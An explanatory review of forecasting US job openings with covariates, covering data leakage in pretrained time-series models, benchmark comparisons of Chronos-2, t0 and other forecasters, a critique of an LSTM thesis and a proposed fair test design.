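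Revised data are the most common source. Carriero and colleagues cite research showing that first estimates of US GDP growth later change by more than one percentage point on average, at an annual rate. They also cite Ghysels and co-authors (2018), who found that macroeconomic variables lost much of their power to predict bond returns when they used only the data available at the time. The 2003 study of asset prices is less exposed to this problem because past share prices and interest rates are not revised.

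Data preparation can also leak information about the future into a model. If an analyst measures how far output was from its trend in 1990 by fitting a smooth trend to data up to 2000, the 1990 figure depends on what happened later. Stock and Watson avoided this with a trend filter that uses only data up to each date. In the 2002 paper they repeated every step at each forecast date, including the outlier checks, the scaling, the estimation of the factors and the choice of lags. Doing any of these steps once on the full sample gives the model a small amount of information about the future.

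The problem is more serious for pretrained forecasters because their training data may include the test series and their outcomes. A model trained on data up to 2024 may have learned what unemployment did in 2009, so an accurate "forecast" of 2009 could simply reflect memorized data. Refitting a large model for each forecast date would solve this but would take too much computation.

Carriero and colleagues trained MACROCAST in two stages to avoid this. They first used about ten million artificial series, which contain no economic history. Then, for each forecast date, they fitted Bayesian VARs, factor models and simple autoregressions to the vintage available on that date, and trained MACROCAST further on data simulated from those models. They also added series made by joining random stretches of the same vintage. The additional training takes nine minutes per vintage because the model has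 only about a million parameters. A small leak of later information remains, since the researchers who decided which series to difference or put in logarithms had used the full revised sample.

They used Chronos-2 and another pretrained model, Moirai2-Small, as released, so leakage may have improved both models' scores. For housing starts and permits twelve months ahead, Chronos-2 had a median RMSE ratio of 0.762, compared with 0.921 for MACROCAST. Some of that lead may come from training on more data, which may have included the values being forecast. The safest test would use only months after Chronos-2 appeared in 2025, but that leaves little more than a year of outcomes, far too few to detect a gain of a few percent.

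## Do neural and pretrained forecasters make better use of covariates?

Boosted trees and neural networks can represent relationships that a linear equation leaves out. Pretrained forecasters can use a covariate without estimating a coefficient for it. In tests of pretrained forecasters, covariates have helped most when their future values were available, as with planned promotions or weather forecasts. They have helped less when only past values were available, which is the case for most economic indicators.

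### Boosted trees and LSTM networks

A decision tree works from a table in which each row is a month. The columns hold lagged values of the target, calendar features and covariates (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026, *t0*), so adding an indicator only means adding columns. The tree divides the rows with thresholds, such as unemployment below 5%, and forecasts the average outcome in the new month's group. Boosting adds up the forecasts of many small trees, fitting each tree to the errors left by the previous ones.

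Suppose a surge in online postings raises next month's job openings by 0.4 million if unemployment is below 5% and has no effect otherwise. Surges and low unemployment each occur in half of all months, independently of each other. A linear regression on indicators for surges and low unemployment estimates that a surge always adds 0.2 million, and its forecasts miss by 0.1 million every month even without noise. A tree that splits on unemployment and then on postings gets all four combinations right. A linear regression could too if the analyst thought to add the product of the two indicators.

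This flexibility requires more data. With 300 months, the two splits leave about 75 months in each group. If the noise in openings has a standard deviation of 0.25 million, each group's average has a standard error of 0.03 million. Six levels of splits would leave 64 groups of about five months each, with a standard error of 0.12 million, which is larger than the linear model's error of 0.1 million. Trees also cannot extrapolate. Once unemployment passes the highest threshold in the tree, further increases do not change the forecast.

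A long short-term memory (LSTM) network processes the months in order. Each month it takes in the target and the covariates together and updates a set of memory cells:

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is new information from this month's inputs and the network's previous output, $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and $i_t$ sets how much of the new information to add. If $f_t$ were always 0.8, the effect of an input on the memory would fade by a fifth each month, as in the earlier transfer function with $v(B)=1-0.8B$. In an LSTM, $f_t$ depends on the inputs, so an effect can last longer in a recession than in a boom.

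A small LSTM with 32 memory cells and four input series has about 4,700 weights, compared with ten coefficients in the regression with ARIMA errors for job openings described earlier. Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, conclude from past studies of energy forecasting that small models often do better when histories are short. They cite an exception: a deep network forecast Belgian electricity prices with an average percentage error of 12.3%, against 13.7% or more for tree methods. The network had six years of hourly data, over 52,000 observations, while US job openings have 311. Forecasters can get more data by training one model on many related series, such as the sales of different products. This approach makes more sense for openings by state or industry than for the national total alone.

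### How a pretrained forecaster takes in covariates

A pretrained forecaster's weights stay fixed when it receives a new series. The user supplies the histories and any known future values, and the model has to infer from the histories how unemployment relates to openings as it makes the forecast. Researchers call this in-context learning.

The t0 models from The Forecasting Company show the steps. The model first rescales each series by its mean and standard deviation and compresses extreme values, so that openings in millions and unemployment in percent are comparable. It then cuts each series into patches of 32 consecutive values and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Attention layers combine information from different patches. In its standard form, attention replaces patch $i$ with a weighted average:

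$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})},$$

where $v_j$ represents the content of patch $j$ and the score $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant it is to patch $i$. With two patches scoring 1 and 0, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The network computes the scores from the data, so the weights differ from one series to the next, unlike the coefficients of a fitted regression.

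Attention along time combines patches of the same series, such as recent openings and openings in the last recession. Attention across series combines patches of different series that cover the same dates, such as openings and unemployment. The smaller t0 model, t0-alpha, has 16 time layers and 8 cross-series layers. Alternating them lets the model capture delayed effects, because information can pass from an earlier unemployment patch to a later one and then across to openings. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM-3.0 also alternate the two kinds of attention.

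The models need to distinguish past-only from known-future covariates. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) gives the network a grid with a row for each series and a column for each future period. The grid contains the actual values of known-future covariates and zeros for the target and past-only covariates, with a marker showing that those values are missing. As with a VAR, the analyst therefore does not have to forecast unemployment separately.

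In t0, the target and past-only covariates attend only backwards in time, while known-future covariates attend in both directions. Two-way attention could leak future target values into the forecast during training. If a holiday variable's December patch absorbed information about December sales, attention along time could carry that information back to the variable's March patch, and attention across variables could then pass it to the March sales forecast. t0 prevents this by letting the target attend to known-future covariates but blocking those covariates from attending to the target.

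Real datasets with informative covariates are scarce, so developers rely on artificial ones. Chronos-2 learned to use covariates entirely from synthetic data, including VARs with randomly chosen links and lags. The synthetic data for t0 include delayed effects and decoy covariates that have no effect. Attaching a small network to an existing model takes less compute. *LightGTS-Cov* (Shang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds about 0.1 million parameters to a model with one million and uses them to correct the original forecast. Unlike Chronos-2 and t0, this add-on needs training on the user's own data.

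### The same model with and without covariates

The cleanest way to measure what covariates contribute is to run one model twice, with them and without them. Meyer and colleagues did this with t0-alpha on fev-bench, a public set of 100 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, retail and economics. Its main measure is the skill score, which compares a model's errors with those of a seasonal naive forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier:

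$$\text{skill} = 100\times\left(1 - \text{geometric mean of } \frac{\text{model's loss}}{\text{naive loss}}\right).$$

The loss measures the accuracy of the whole predicted distribution. A skill of 0 means a model's losses match those of the naive forecast, and a skill of 40 means they are 40% lower on average.

| Covariates | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Gain (95% interval) | Tasks improved |
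|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-future (some tasks also have past-only) | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.9) | 19 |
| Past-only | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 2.7 (1.0 to 4.2) | 9 |

The average loss fell by 10% in the first row, from 63.3% of the naive forecast's loss to 57.0%, and by 4% in the second.

A few tasks had much larger gains than the rest. For German electricity prices, adding the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut the loss by 51%. For daily sales at the drugstore chain Rossmann, adding promotions, holidays and opening days cut it by 43%. These two tasks account for about two-fifths of the average gain across all 30, and the other 28 had an average reduction of between 6% and 7%. Covariates increased the loss on 11 of the 30 tasks, by as much as 15% for an electricity series with weather data. The model does not reliably ignore unhelpful covariates,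 even though its training included decoys.

Meyer and colleagues also shifted the two covariates in the German price task by up to 64 hours. A 16-hour shift roughly doubled the loss, which removed nearly all the benefit of the covariates. Getting an indicator's publication dates right may therefore matter as much for these models as for a regression.

T0's developers ran this test themselves. T0-alpha's training data also overlapped with several of the benchmark's datasets, including the FRED-MD database of US economic series, although both runs had that advantage.

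In 2025, Ansari and colleagues ran a similar comparison on their own model, Chronos-2, using fev-bench, which several of them had helped build. They divided its tasks into 32 with a single target, 26 with several targets and 42 with covariates. Sharing information between series helped most on the tasks with covariates and only modestly on those with several targets. The extended paper, *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), reports an average gain of 4.1 points in a measure of point forecast accuracy over all 100 tasks. The full version of Chronos-2 can also learn from other target series in the same batch, so this gain is not purely the effect of covariates, whereas the t0 test changed only the covariates.

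The modest gain with several targets fits the earlier algebra of final equations, in which a target's history reflects what affects it. Ansari and colleagues suggest a related explanation. Takens's embedding theorem implies that past values of one variable can often reconstruct the dynamics of a whole system. A good univariate model with a long enough history may therefore capture much of what a multivariate model does.

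Univariate models still rank fairly high on fev-bench, as these scores from September 2026 show.

| Model | Takes covariates | Skill, all 100 tasks | Skill, 42 tasks with covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3.0 | Yes | 48.7 | 48.2 |
| Chronos-2 | Yes | 47.3 | 47.0 |
| t0-beta | Yes | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| TiRex | No | 42.6 | 38.7 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | No | 42.2 | 37.4 |
| t0-alpha | Yes | 42.2 | 39.7 |

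Meyer and colleagues offer two interpretations. Accuracy on the target's own history may come first, since covariates cannot make up for a model that forecasts the target poorly, or the benchmark may not isolate skill with covariates very well. The table partly supports both. On the 42 tasks with covariates, t0-alpha is only one point ahead of TiRex, which ignores them. But the gap between TimesFM-3.0 and TiRex grows from 6.1 points on all tasks to 9.5 on those 42, so the overall ranking understates what the best models gain from covariates.

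### Energy and river flow

Covariates help more clearly in the FETS energy benchmark, which covers 54 datasets with forecast horizons of one to three days. Most covariates are calendar features and weather forecasts. Obermeier and colleagues used only weather forecasts that were at least nine hours old when each energy forecast began, so this is an ex ante test. The table gives the median RMSE divided by the average size of the target.

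| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.573 | 0.472 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.586 | 0.474 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.587 | 0.593 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | – | 0.611 |
| Random forest | – | 0.696 |

Covariates reduced the median error of Chronos-2 by 18% and that of TiRex-2 by 19%. TimesFM-2.5, which was not designed to take covariates, did not improve. The tree models had the same kinds of covariates, were tuned automatically, and trained on each target's full history, but still had larger errors.

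The gains from weather covariates depended heavily on what was being forecast. For wind, solar and similar generation, covariates lowered the error of Chronos-2 from 0.562 to 0.347. For individual households' electricity use, the error was 0.785 without them and 0.791 with them. Chronos-2 with covariates did not differ significantly from Chronos-2 without them in a test based on the models' ranks across all 54 series, perhaps because many of the series gained little.

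River flow is an even stronger case. Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on 1,582 German river catchments, in a simulation that treats the weather as known. At the median site, Chronos-2 accounted for 15% of the variation in flow without weather data and 68% with it. An ensemble of LSTMs trained on all the catchments reached 90%, so specialised training was still better when there was plenty of data. After further training on the same data, Chronos-2 matched the ensemble.

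### Covariates outside their past range

Forecasters often want to know what would happen if a covariate took a value it has never had before. Pan, Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *CovNovBench*, tested six pretrained models on this problem, using 88,476 series from a tumour simulator, German rivers and hospital records. They studied treatment covariates, which represent actions or exposures that should affect the target. If past doses of a drug were 1 and 3, a future dose of 2 is within the past range, but a dose of 4 is novel, as is a type of treatment the patient has never received.

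Errors were higher with novel values in 52 of 54 comparisons within the same model and dataset. The two exceptions came from TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-1.1, when simulated hospital patients switched to a new treatment. In the tumour data, starting treatment for the first time gave errors roughly 24 to 57 times as large as those for familiar treatments. The increases were much smaller in the real hospital data.

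Some of this increase is unavoidable. If a patient has never received chemotherapy, their history can't show how the tumour will respond. Novel values may also cause larger movements in the target, which are harder for any model to forecast. The results therefore suggest that these forecasts are unreliable, but they are weaker evidence that pretrained models use covariates worse than a regression would.

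*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does include simple regressions. It takes 100 target series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and adds known effects of one to five covariates. Each history contains events that temporarily move the covariates away from their usual values. In each of the 37,665 tasks, the future event either repeats a past one (Replay) or takes the covariates beyond their past range (Novel). Skill here is the reduction in error relative to repeating the last value.

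| Model | Skill, Replay | Skill, Novel |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3 | 42.6 |
| TS-ICL (pretrained forecaster) | 80.4 | 23.6 |
| XGBoost | 65.0 | 6.7 |
| Linear regression | 49.0 | −6.7 |

The general-purpose language models Claude and Gemini, which received the numbers as text, did best overall. Among the pretrained forecasters, t0-gamma did best over both kinds of task, with a skill of 64.5 against 72.5 for Claude. It took 0.04 seconds per series, compared with about four and a half minutes for Claude.

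All the models did worse on Novel futures, especially when several covariates changed at once. Claude's skill on Novel futures was about 75 with one covariate but 19 with five. More past events helped, and Chronos-2's skill on Novel futures rose from 6 with the fewest to 35 with the most.

The linear regression is a weak baseline. It used only the covariates from the same time step and no past values of the target, and a straight line extrapolates badly when the true effect is curved, as many effects in these simulations were. A regression with ARIMA errors would also have modelled the target's persistence, so the benchmark does not show how pretrained forecasters compare with the methods in the earlier sections.

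Economic forecasters face the same problem in a crisis. Between December 2000, when the job openings data begin, and early 2020, US unemployment never exceeded 10%. In April 2020 it was above 14%, so a model fitted only to that history would have had to extrapolate.

### How much applies to monthly economic data?

Most of the large gains came from hourly or daily data with covariates whose future values were known or well forecast. Indicators such as unemployment are monthly, and their future values are neither known nor well forecast. The fev-bench result for past-only covariates is closer to economic forecasting, and three of its 12 tasks use the macroeconomic databases FRED-MD, FRED-QD and GVAR. But the other nine concern wind power, shop transactions and Covid-19, so the average gain of 2.7 points is weak evidence about job openings. The FRED tasks also appear to use 2025 vintages rather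 than real-time data.

A short history matters less for forecasting the target alone than for learning a covariate's effect, which requires enough examples of that effect. When Meyer and colleagues gave t0-alpha only the last 64 observations, errors rose by 42% for hourly series but by only 3.7% for daily and slower ones. The job openings data fill only about ten of t0's 32-month patches and cover few recessions. The *WhatIf-Bench* results suggest that this is too little data for reliable forecasts of unfamiliar conditions, although its simulated events are not much like recessions.

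The most relevant positive result comes from Ansari and colleagues, who forecast monthly German consumer prices for 110 product groups in 2021–2025. When Chronos-2 forecast each group separately, it was about as accurate as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing. When it forecast related groups together, such as different kinds of food, it was significantly more accurate than either method at horizons of 3 and 12 months. However, the significance test treated each combination of product group and forecast date as independent, even though prices moved together during the inflation of those years. The evidence is therefore weaker than the reported p-values below 0.001 suggest.

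Those gains came from closely related price series, not from an outside indicator. That task is more like forecasting openings in several industries together than adding unemployment or online postings to a forecast of national openings. The MACROCAST comparison did not isolate the effect of an outside indicator either. Running Chronos-2 with and without covariates on past vintages of job openings would isolate it, and would take little computing because the model can forecast 100 series in under a second. But to avoid data leakage, the test would have to be limited to outcomes from after the model's release.

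## What does the evidence on US job openings show?

It is unclear whether covariates improve forecasts of US job openings. Kim (2025), in *Forecasting Labor Demand*, found that a neural network with 20 covariates was more accurate than ARIMA and SARIMA, but the network, the covariates or the test design could explain the difference. Online job postings closely track the official figures and come out weeks earlier, but one company's forecasts based on them have been only slightly more accurate than assuming no change.

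### The official figures

The figures come from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The bureau first published them in 2002, with data going back to December 2000, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Once arcane job openings survey becomes darling of Fed's eye*.

Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, a job counts as open if a specific position exists with work available, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside the workplace. The survey counts positions open on the last business day of the month and leaves out those that have been filled but whose new hire has not yet started. The openings rate is the number of openings as a percentage of all jobs, filled and unfilled.

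The US had 7.739 million job openings in October 2026, a rate of 4.6% (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting*, 2026). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) shows that the rate had fallen from a peak of 7.5% in March 2022 to 4.0% in December 2025. The October figure was published on 1 December, 32 days after the date it describes. Economists had expected fewer than 7.45 million openings (ABC News, *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October*, 2026), which was about 0.3 million too low even though the month had already ended.

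Part of that surprise may be sampling error, which limits how well anyone can forecast the published figure. For illustration, suppose the true number of openings follows a random walk whose monthly changes have a standard deviation of 0.15 million, and the survey adds independent errors of the same size. The best forecast from past published figures then has an error of 0.24 million. A covariate that gave the true number for the month would reduce this to 0.15 million, and only a covariate related to the survey's sampling errors could do better.

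Falling response rates have probably made the errors larger. The average rate dropped from 58% in summer 2019 to 32% in summer 2023, according to the FRED Blog (2023). In a sample of fixed size, that would raise the standard error by about 35%. The bureau gives the remaining respondents more weight, which biases the estimates if employers who don't reply have different numbers of openings from those who do.

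Some of the published total also comes from a model. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* handbook explains that new workplaces take about a year to enter the list from which the bureau draws its sample. The bureau therefore estimates their openings by estimating their hires from past patterns and multiplying by the ratio of openings to hires among respondents. Each month it also scales the survey to match payroll employment, so a forecast that uses payroll employment as a covariate is using a figure that helps determine the target.

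The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each figure a month later, when late replies arrive, and revises the last five years of data once a year. Job openings for July 2025 first appeared as 7.181 million, became 7.208 million a month later, and stood at 7.089 million in the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026) of 1 September 2026. The first revision averaged only about 40,000 for the first seven months of 2025, but it was 177,000 for June 2026. The annual revision can matter more. The one in March 2026 lowered average openings for 2025 from 7.3 to 7.1 million, according to KPMG's *Job openings rise, layoffs fall* (2026).

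### Kim's comparison of an LSTM with univariate models

Kim trained the models on monthly data from January 2001 to December 2014 (168 months, or 70% of the data) and tested them on the 72 months from January 2015 to December 2020. To choose covariates, Kim used CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, to select the 20 most useful from a much larger set. The selected covariates include retail sales, corporate profits, import prices, payroll growth and an index of economic optimism. Kim then compared an LSTM that used these covariates against several univariate models, including Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend and a seasonal pattern. The results are averages over 50 runs.

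| Model | RMSE, lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Mean RMSE | Mean MAPE as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1,789 | 1,792 | 1,721 | 1,784 | 1,772 | 24.45 |
| SARIMA | 1,437 | 1,405 | 1,015 | 1,455 | 1,328 | 17.38 |
| Holt-Winters | – | 821 | 788 | 1,430 | 1,013 | 10.42 |
| LSTM | 785 | 740 | 755 | 1,037 | 829 | 0.11 |

The RMSEs appear to be in thousands of openings. Kim concludes that the LSTM did best because it uses outside indicators and captures nonlinear patterns. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because no model had one feature without the other. (Kim writes in one sentence that the covariates went into every model, but explains elsewhere that ARIMA, SARIMA and Holt-Winters cannot use them.) Kim did not test an LSTM without covariates, which would have shown what the network contributed, or a regression with ARIMA errors or a VAR, which would have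 shown what the covariates could do in a linear model.

The LSTM's lead over Holt-Winters is also smaller than the averages suggest. Holt-Winters has no result at lag 1. The LSTM's RMSE is only 10% lower at lag 2 and 4% lower at lag 3, and most of the difference comes from lag 4.

The LSTM may not have had the lowest percentage error. Its printed MAPE of 0.11 looks like a fraction, which would make it 11%, slightly worse than the 10.42% for Holt-Winters. This is an inference, but the MAPE cannot be 0.11%. That would mean an average miss of about 7,000 openings, and 72 misses with that average could produce an RMSE of at most about 60,000, far below the reported 829,000.

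Kim does not state when each forecast was made or what "lag" means in the table. It could be the number of past months a model used or the number of months ahead it forecast. ARIMA's errors are about as large as a flat forecast made at the end of 2014 would have produced, since US openings rose from about 5 million then to more than 7 million in late 2018. A forecast updated every month should have done far better, so the univariate models probably forecast all six years from a single date, while the LSTM received new covariate values as the test went on. If so, the test compared a six-year forecast with something closer to a nowcast.

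Another problem is that Kim filled gaps in the data backward, copying the next available value into earlier months. In the thesis's data tables, refinery use of crude oil is −0.191 and gasoline stocks are −1.726 in every month from 2001 to 2014, the entire training period. A tree cannot split on a column that never changes, so CatBoost probably selected these two covariates using data from the test period. The LSTM could not have learned their effects from the training data, but its forecasts could still change once the covariates began to vary.

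Some columns also seem to have the wrong labels. The "employment-to-population ratio" has values around 140,000, which look like employment counted in thousands. The "current account balance" is always positive and rises from 176 to 262, like a price index, although the United States ran a deficit throughout. Wrong labels do not change the forecasts, but they undermine the economic reasons Kim gives for each covariate.

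Finally, the network is very large for the data. It has six layers and about 390,000 weights, uses no regularisation, and was trained on 168 months of data.

### Which covariates are plausible?

A useful covariate for job openings should be published before the openings data, and there should be a reason to expect the two to move together. The table shows the data a forecaster would have on 4 December 2026, the scheduled date of the November jobs report, when the latest openings figure would be for October.

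| Covariate | Latest data | Connection with openings | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online postings | Late November | Employers advertise open positions | Short history and changing advertising habits |
| New claims for unemployment benefits | Week ending 28 November | Employers who lay off staff usually recruit less | Openings can fall without layoffs |
| Unemployment rate | November | Beveridge curve | The curve shifts |
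| Hires and quits | October | Hiring fills openings, and quits create them | Published with openings |

**Online postings** have the most direct connection to job openings. The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of its postings, set to 100 on 1 February 2020. The Economic Policy Institute's *Historically, Indeed job posting closely relate to total job openings* regresses official openings on Indeed's new postings from October 2020 to August 2025 and finds that each extra point on the index goes with about 65,000 more openings, with an $R^2$ of 0.91.

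The high $R^2$ mostly reflects the large rise and fall in both series. The institute's monthly table implies an average miss of 0.40 million, even though the regression was fitted to those months. Assuming openings would stay at the previous month's level gives an average miss of 0.37 million.

Postings look more useful with a model for the regression's errors. Openings were below the regression's prediction for 15 straight months from May 2023 and above it for 11 straight months from October 2024. With the institute's coefficients and an AR(1) model for the errors, the RMSE falls from 0.48 million to 0.40 million, 11% below the no-change forecast's 0.45 million. This gain applies to nowcasts that use the same month's postings. It would probably be smaller in a real test because these calculations use revised data and coefficients fitted to the same months.

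The relationship can also change when the cost of advertising jobs changes. Employ America's *A Vacant Metric* (2022) argues that changes in the cost of posting jobs online make vacancy figures hard to compare over time. Cajner and Ratner (2016), in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, used the dates when Craigslist raised its prices in different cities to estimate the effect on online postings. A price rise could reduce postings even if employers want to fill just as many jobs.

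More recently, the two measures have diverged. KPMG's *Labor market holds steady* (2026) reports that Indeed's postings had been flat for almost a year by September 2026. Over roughly the same period, official openings fell to about 6.5 million in December, rose to 7.6 million in April and were 7.3 million in July. A model based mainly on postings would have missed most of these movements, though some may have been survey noise.

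**The unemployment rate** is related to openings through the Beveridge curve, the tendency for openings to be high when unemployment is low. A simple matching model shows why. Let $u$ be unemployment and $v$ openings, both as shares of the labour force, let $s$ be the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month, and suppose that monthly hires are $A\sqrt{uv}$, where $A$ measures how easily workers and jobs find each other. Unemployment is steady when hires equal separations, $s(1-u)$, which gives

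$$v = \frac{1}{u}\left(\frac{s(1-u)}{A}\right)^2.$$

If unemployment falls from 5% to 4% and nothing else changes, openings rise by 28%. But if $A$ falls by 10%, the whole curve shifts, and openings are 23% higher at every unemployment rate.

The relationship between unemployment and job openings can shift a lot. Unemployment was about 3.6% both at the end of 2019 and in March 2022, but the openings rate rose from a little over 4% to 7.5%. A regression in levels fitted to data from before 2020 would have underpredicted openings in March 2022 by nearly half. Differencing lets the model adjust to such a shift, but the forecast then relies on monthly changes in unemployment, which are usually small and noisy.

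Unemployment's main advantage may be that it is usually published about four weeks before job openings for the same month. After the government shutdown in autumn 2025, however, the bureau published openings for September and October together in December. It never produced an unemployment rate for October (Fortune, 2025).

**Jobless claims** are published weekly with almost no delay, so they should be most useful when a recession begins. At other times, employers can cut recruitment without laying anyone off, so openings can change while layoffs don't. In October 2026, for example, openings rose by 214,000 while the layoff rate stayed at its September level of 1.0%.

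**Hires and quits** come from the same survey as job openings and are released on the same day, so a forecaster can use them only with a lag. They may still help, since workers tend to quit when they expect to find another job, and many employers then look for a replacement. However, today's openings also lead to later hires, so the influence runs in both directions.

### Have postings-based forecasts worked?

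*An algorithm for predicting job vacancies using online job postings in Australia* (Evans, Mason and colleagues, 2023) uses postings to fill gaps in the official Australian estimates, which are accurate but infrequent and late. For the United States, LinkUp, a company that sells data on job listings, publishes forecasts of JOLTS openings. In early 2020 it reported 93.8% accuracy over the previous nine months.

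That figure is hard to judge without a benchmark. If accuracy is 100 minus the average percentage error, repeating the last published number would have scored 96% in a more recent set of 16 months between June 2024 and July 2026. The next table compares LinkUp's forecasts for those months with the first official releases. It also includes economists' consensus forecasts, taken from FX Blue's *JOLTS Job Openings* and, for July 2026, MNI's *JOLTS Job Openings*.

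| Forecast | Average miss (millions) | RMSE (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkUp | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Economists' consensus | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| No change from the last published figure | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The LinkUp forecasts' RMSE was 13% lower than the no-change forecasts', but 16 months are too few to rule out luck. The t-statistic for the difference in squared errors is only about 0.9. The LinkUp forecasts had the right direction of change in 10 of the 16 months, the same number as always predicting a fall would have achieved.

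The results varied a lot from month to month. For December 2024, LinkUp forecast 7.64 million openings and the consensus was 8.0 million. The first release was 7.60 million. For November, LinkUp forecast 7.50 million, but the bureau reported 8.098 million. The 16-month sample also leaves out some months, including April 2026, when openings exceeded the consensus by more than 0.7 million, and adding one such month could change the ranking.

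LinkUp's forecasts do come early. LinkUp (2026) published its July forecast on 12 August, nearly three weeks before the official release. Matching the consensus that far ahead would be useful to someone who needs the number early.

Over the 35 months from June 2023 to April 2026, the consensus forecast missed by an average of 0.31 million, against 0.34 million for the no-change forecast. Professional forecasters can look at postings, claims and unemployment before they answer, so their small advantage suggests that much of the monthly movement in first releases is hard to predict from public data. For September 2025, the forecasts reported by CME Group ranged from 7.18 to 7.40 million, but the published figure was 7.658 million.

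### A fairer comparison

The test design below runs each type of model with and without covariates to isolate their effect. It does not include results.

| Type of model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | SARIMA | Regression with ARIMA errors of the same orders |
| Bayesian | Autoregression with the same lags and prior | Small Bayesian VAR |
| Neural | LSTM using past openings | The same LSTM with covariates added |

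A no-change forecast is another benchmark. The difference within each row is the effect of covariates in that type of model. The differences within the first column show whether a more complicated model helps by itself.

The researcher forecasts US job openings on the day of each monthly jobs report. For example, on 4 December 2026 the latest openings figure is for October, so the forecasts would be for November, January, April and the following October (1, 3, 6 and 12 months later). The main score compares each forecast with the first published value. A second score uses the value published a year later, which leaves time for revisions to correct some of the survey's errors.

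Each forecast uses only the data vintages available on its date, which an archive such as the St. Louis Fed's ALFRED can supply. The covariates are the unemployment rate, jobless claims and quits. The researcher leaves missing values missing or fills them only from earlier data. The test uses the actual publication dates for autumn 2025, so a forecast made in November 2025 starts from August's job openings.

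The first forecast uses data up to December 2012, which gives 145 months for estimation, and the researcher refits every model each month after that. This yields 166 one-month-ahead forecasts, for January 2013 to October 2026. At each date, the researcher chooses the lags, scaling, tightness of the prior and size of the network from earlier data, and does not adjust them after seeing the scores.

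All the models use the logarithm of seasonally adjusted job openings, and the SARIMA search can include seasonal terms if any seasonal pattern remains. For the first target month, the regression uses that month's unemployment and claims, which are already available. For later months, it uses forecasts of the covariates. To give the VAR the same information, the researcher revises its first forecast using the newly published values. With four series and 12 lags, the VAR is small enough to estimate with a Minnesota prior.

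The LSTM should be much smaller than Kim's. With eight memory cells and four input series, it has about 425 weights. Its results depend on the random starting weights, so the researcher averages forecasts from the same number of starts, perhaps 20, for each version. A pretrained forecaster would be easier to run, but its training data might include the outcomes being forecast.

New jobless claims rose from about 0.2 million a week to about 6 million in the spring of 2020, and a single month that extreme can dominate a regression. Suppose a covariate has a variance of 1 over 200 ordinary months and a value of 20 in one extreme month. The ordinary months together add 200 to the covariate's sum of squares and the extreme month adds 400, so the extreme month has two-thirds of the weight in estimating the coefficient.

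For forecasts made after June 2020, the researcher could give each month from March to June its own indicator variable in the regression and leave those months out of the LSTM's training targets. Indicators are not enough for the VAR, because the extreme values remain among its lags for another year. The researcher could treat the four months as missing in the VAR and fill them in with a Kalman filter. Forecasts made during those months would not be adjusted, because nobody then knew how long the disruption would last.

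A miss of 2 million in one month adds 4.0 to the sum of squared errors, while 165 ordinary months with misses of 0.3 million add about 15 in total. The main comparison would therefore leave out targets from March to June 2020. A second table would include them, because jobless claims should be most useful in a sudden downturn.

**Online postings.** Indeed's index starts too late for the main test, so postings need a shorter test. If the first forecast is for January 2023, there are 46 one-month forecasts up to October 2026, and the models start with less than three years of postings data. The researcher would run each model on the other covariates, with and without postings, and compare the two versions.

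Neither test could detect small gains. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, covariates would have to cut the mean squared error by about 11% for the difference to typically be significant in the main test, and by about 20% in the postings test. The bureau also publishes openings for each state and for many industries, which would give many more forecasts to score. But the forecast errors for different states would tend to move together, so 50 states would provide less than 50 times as much evidence.
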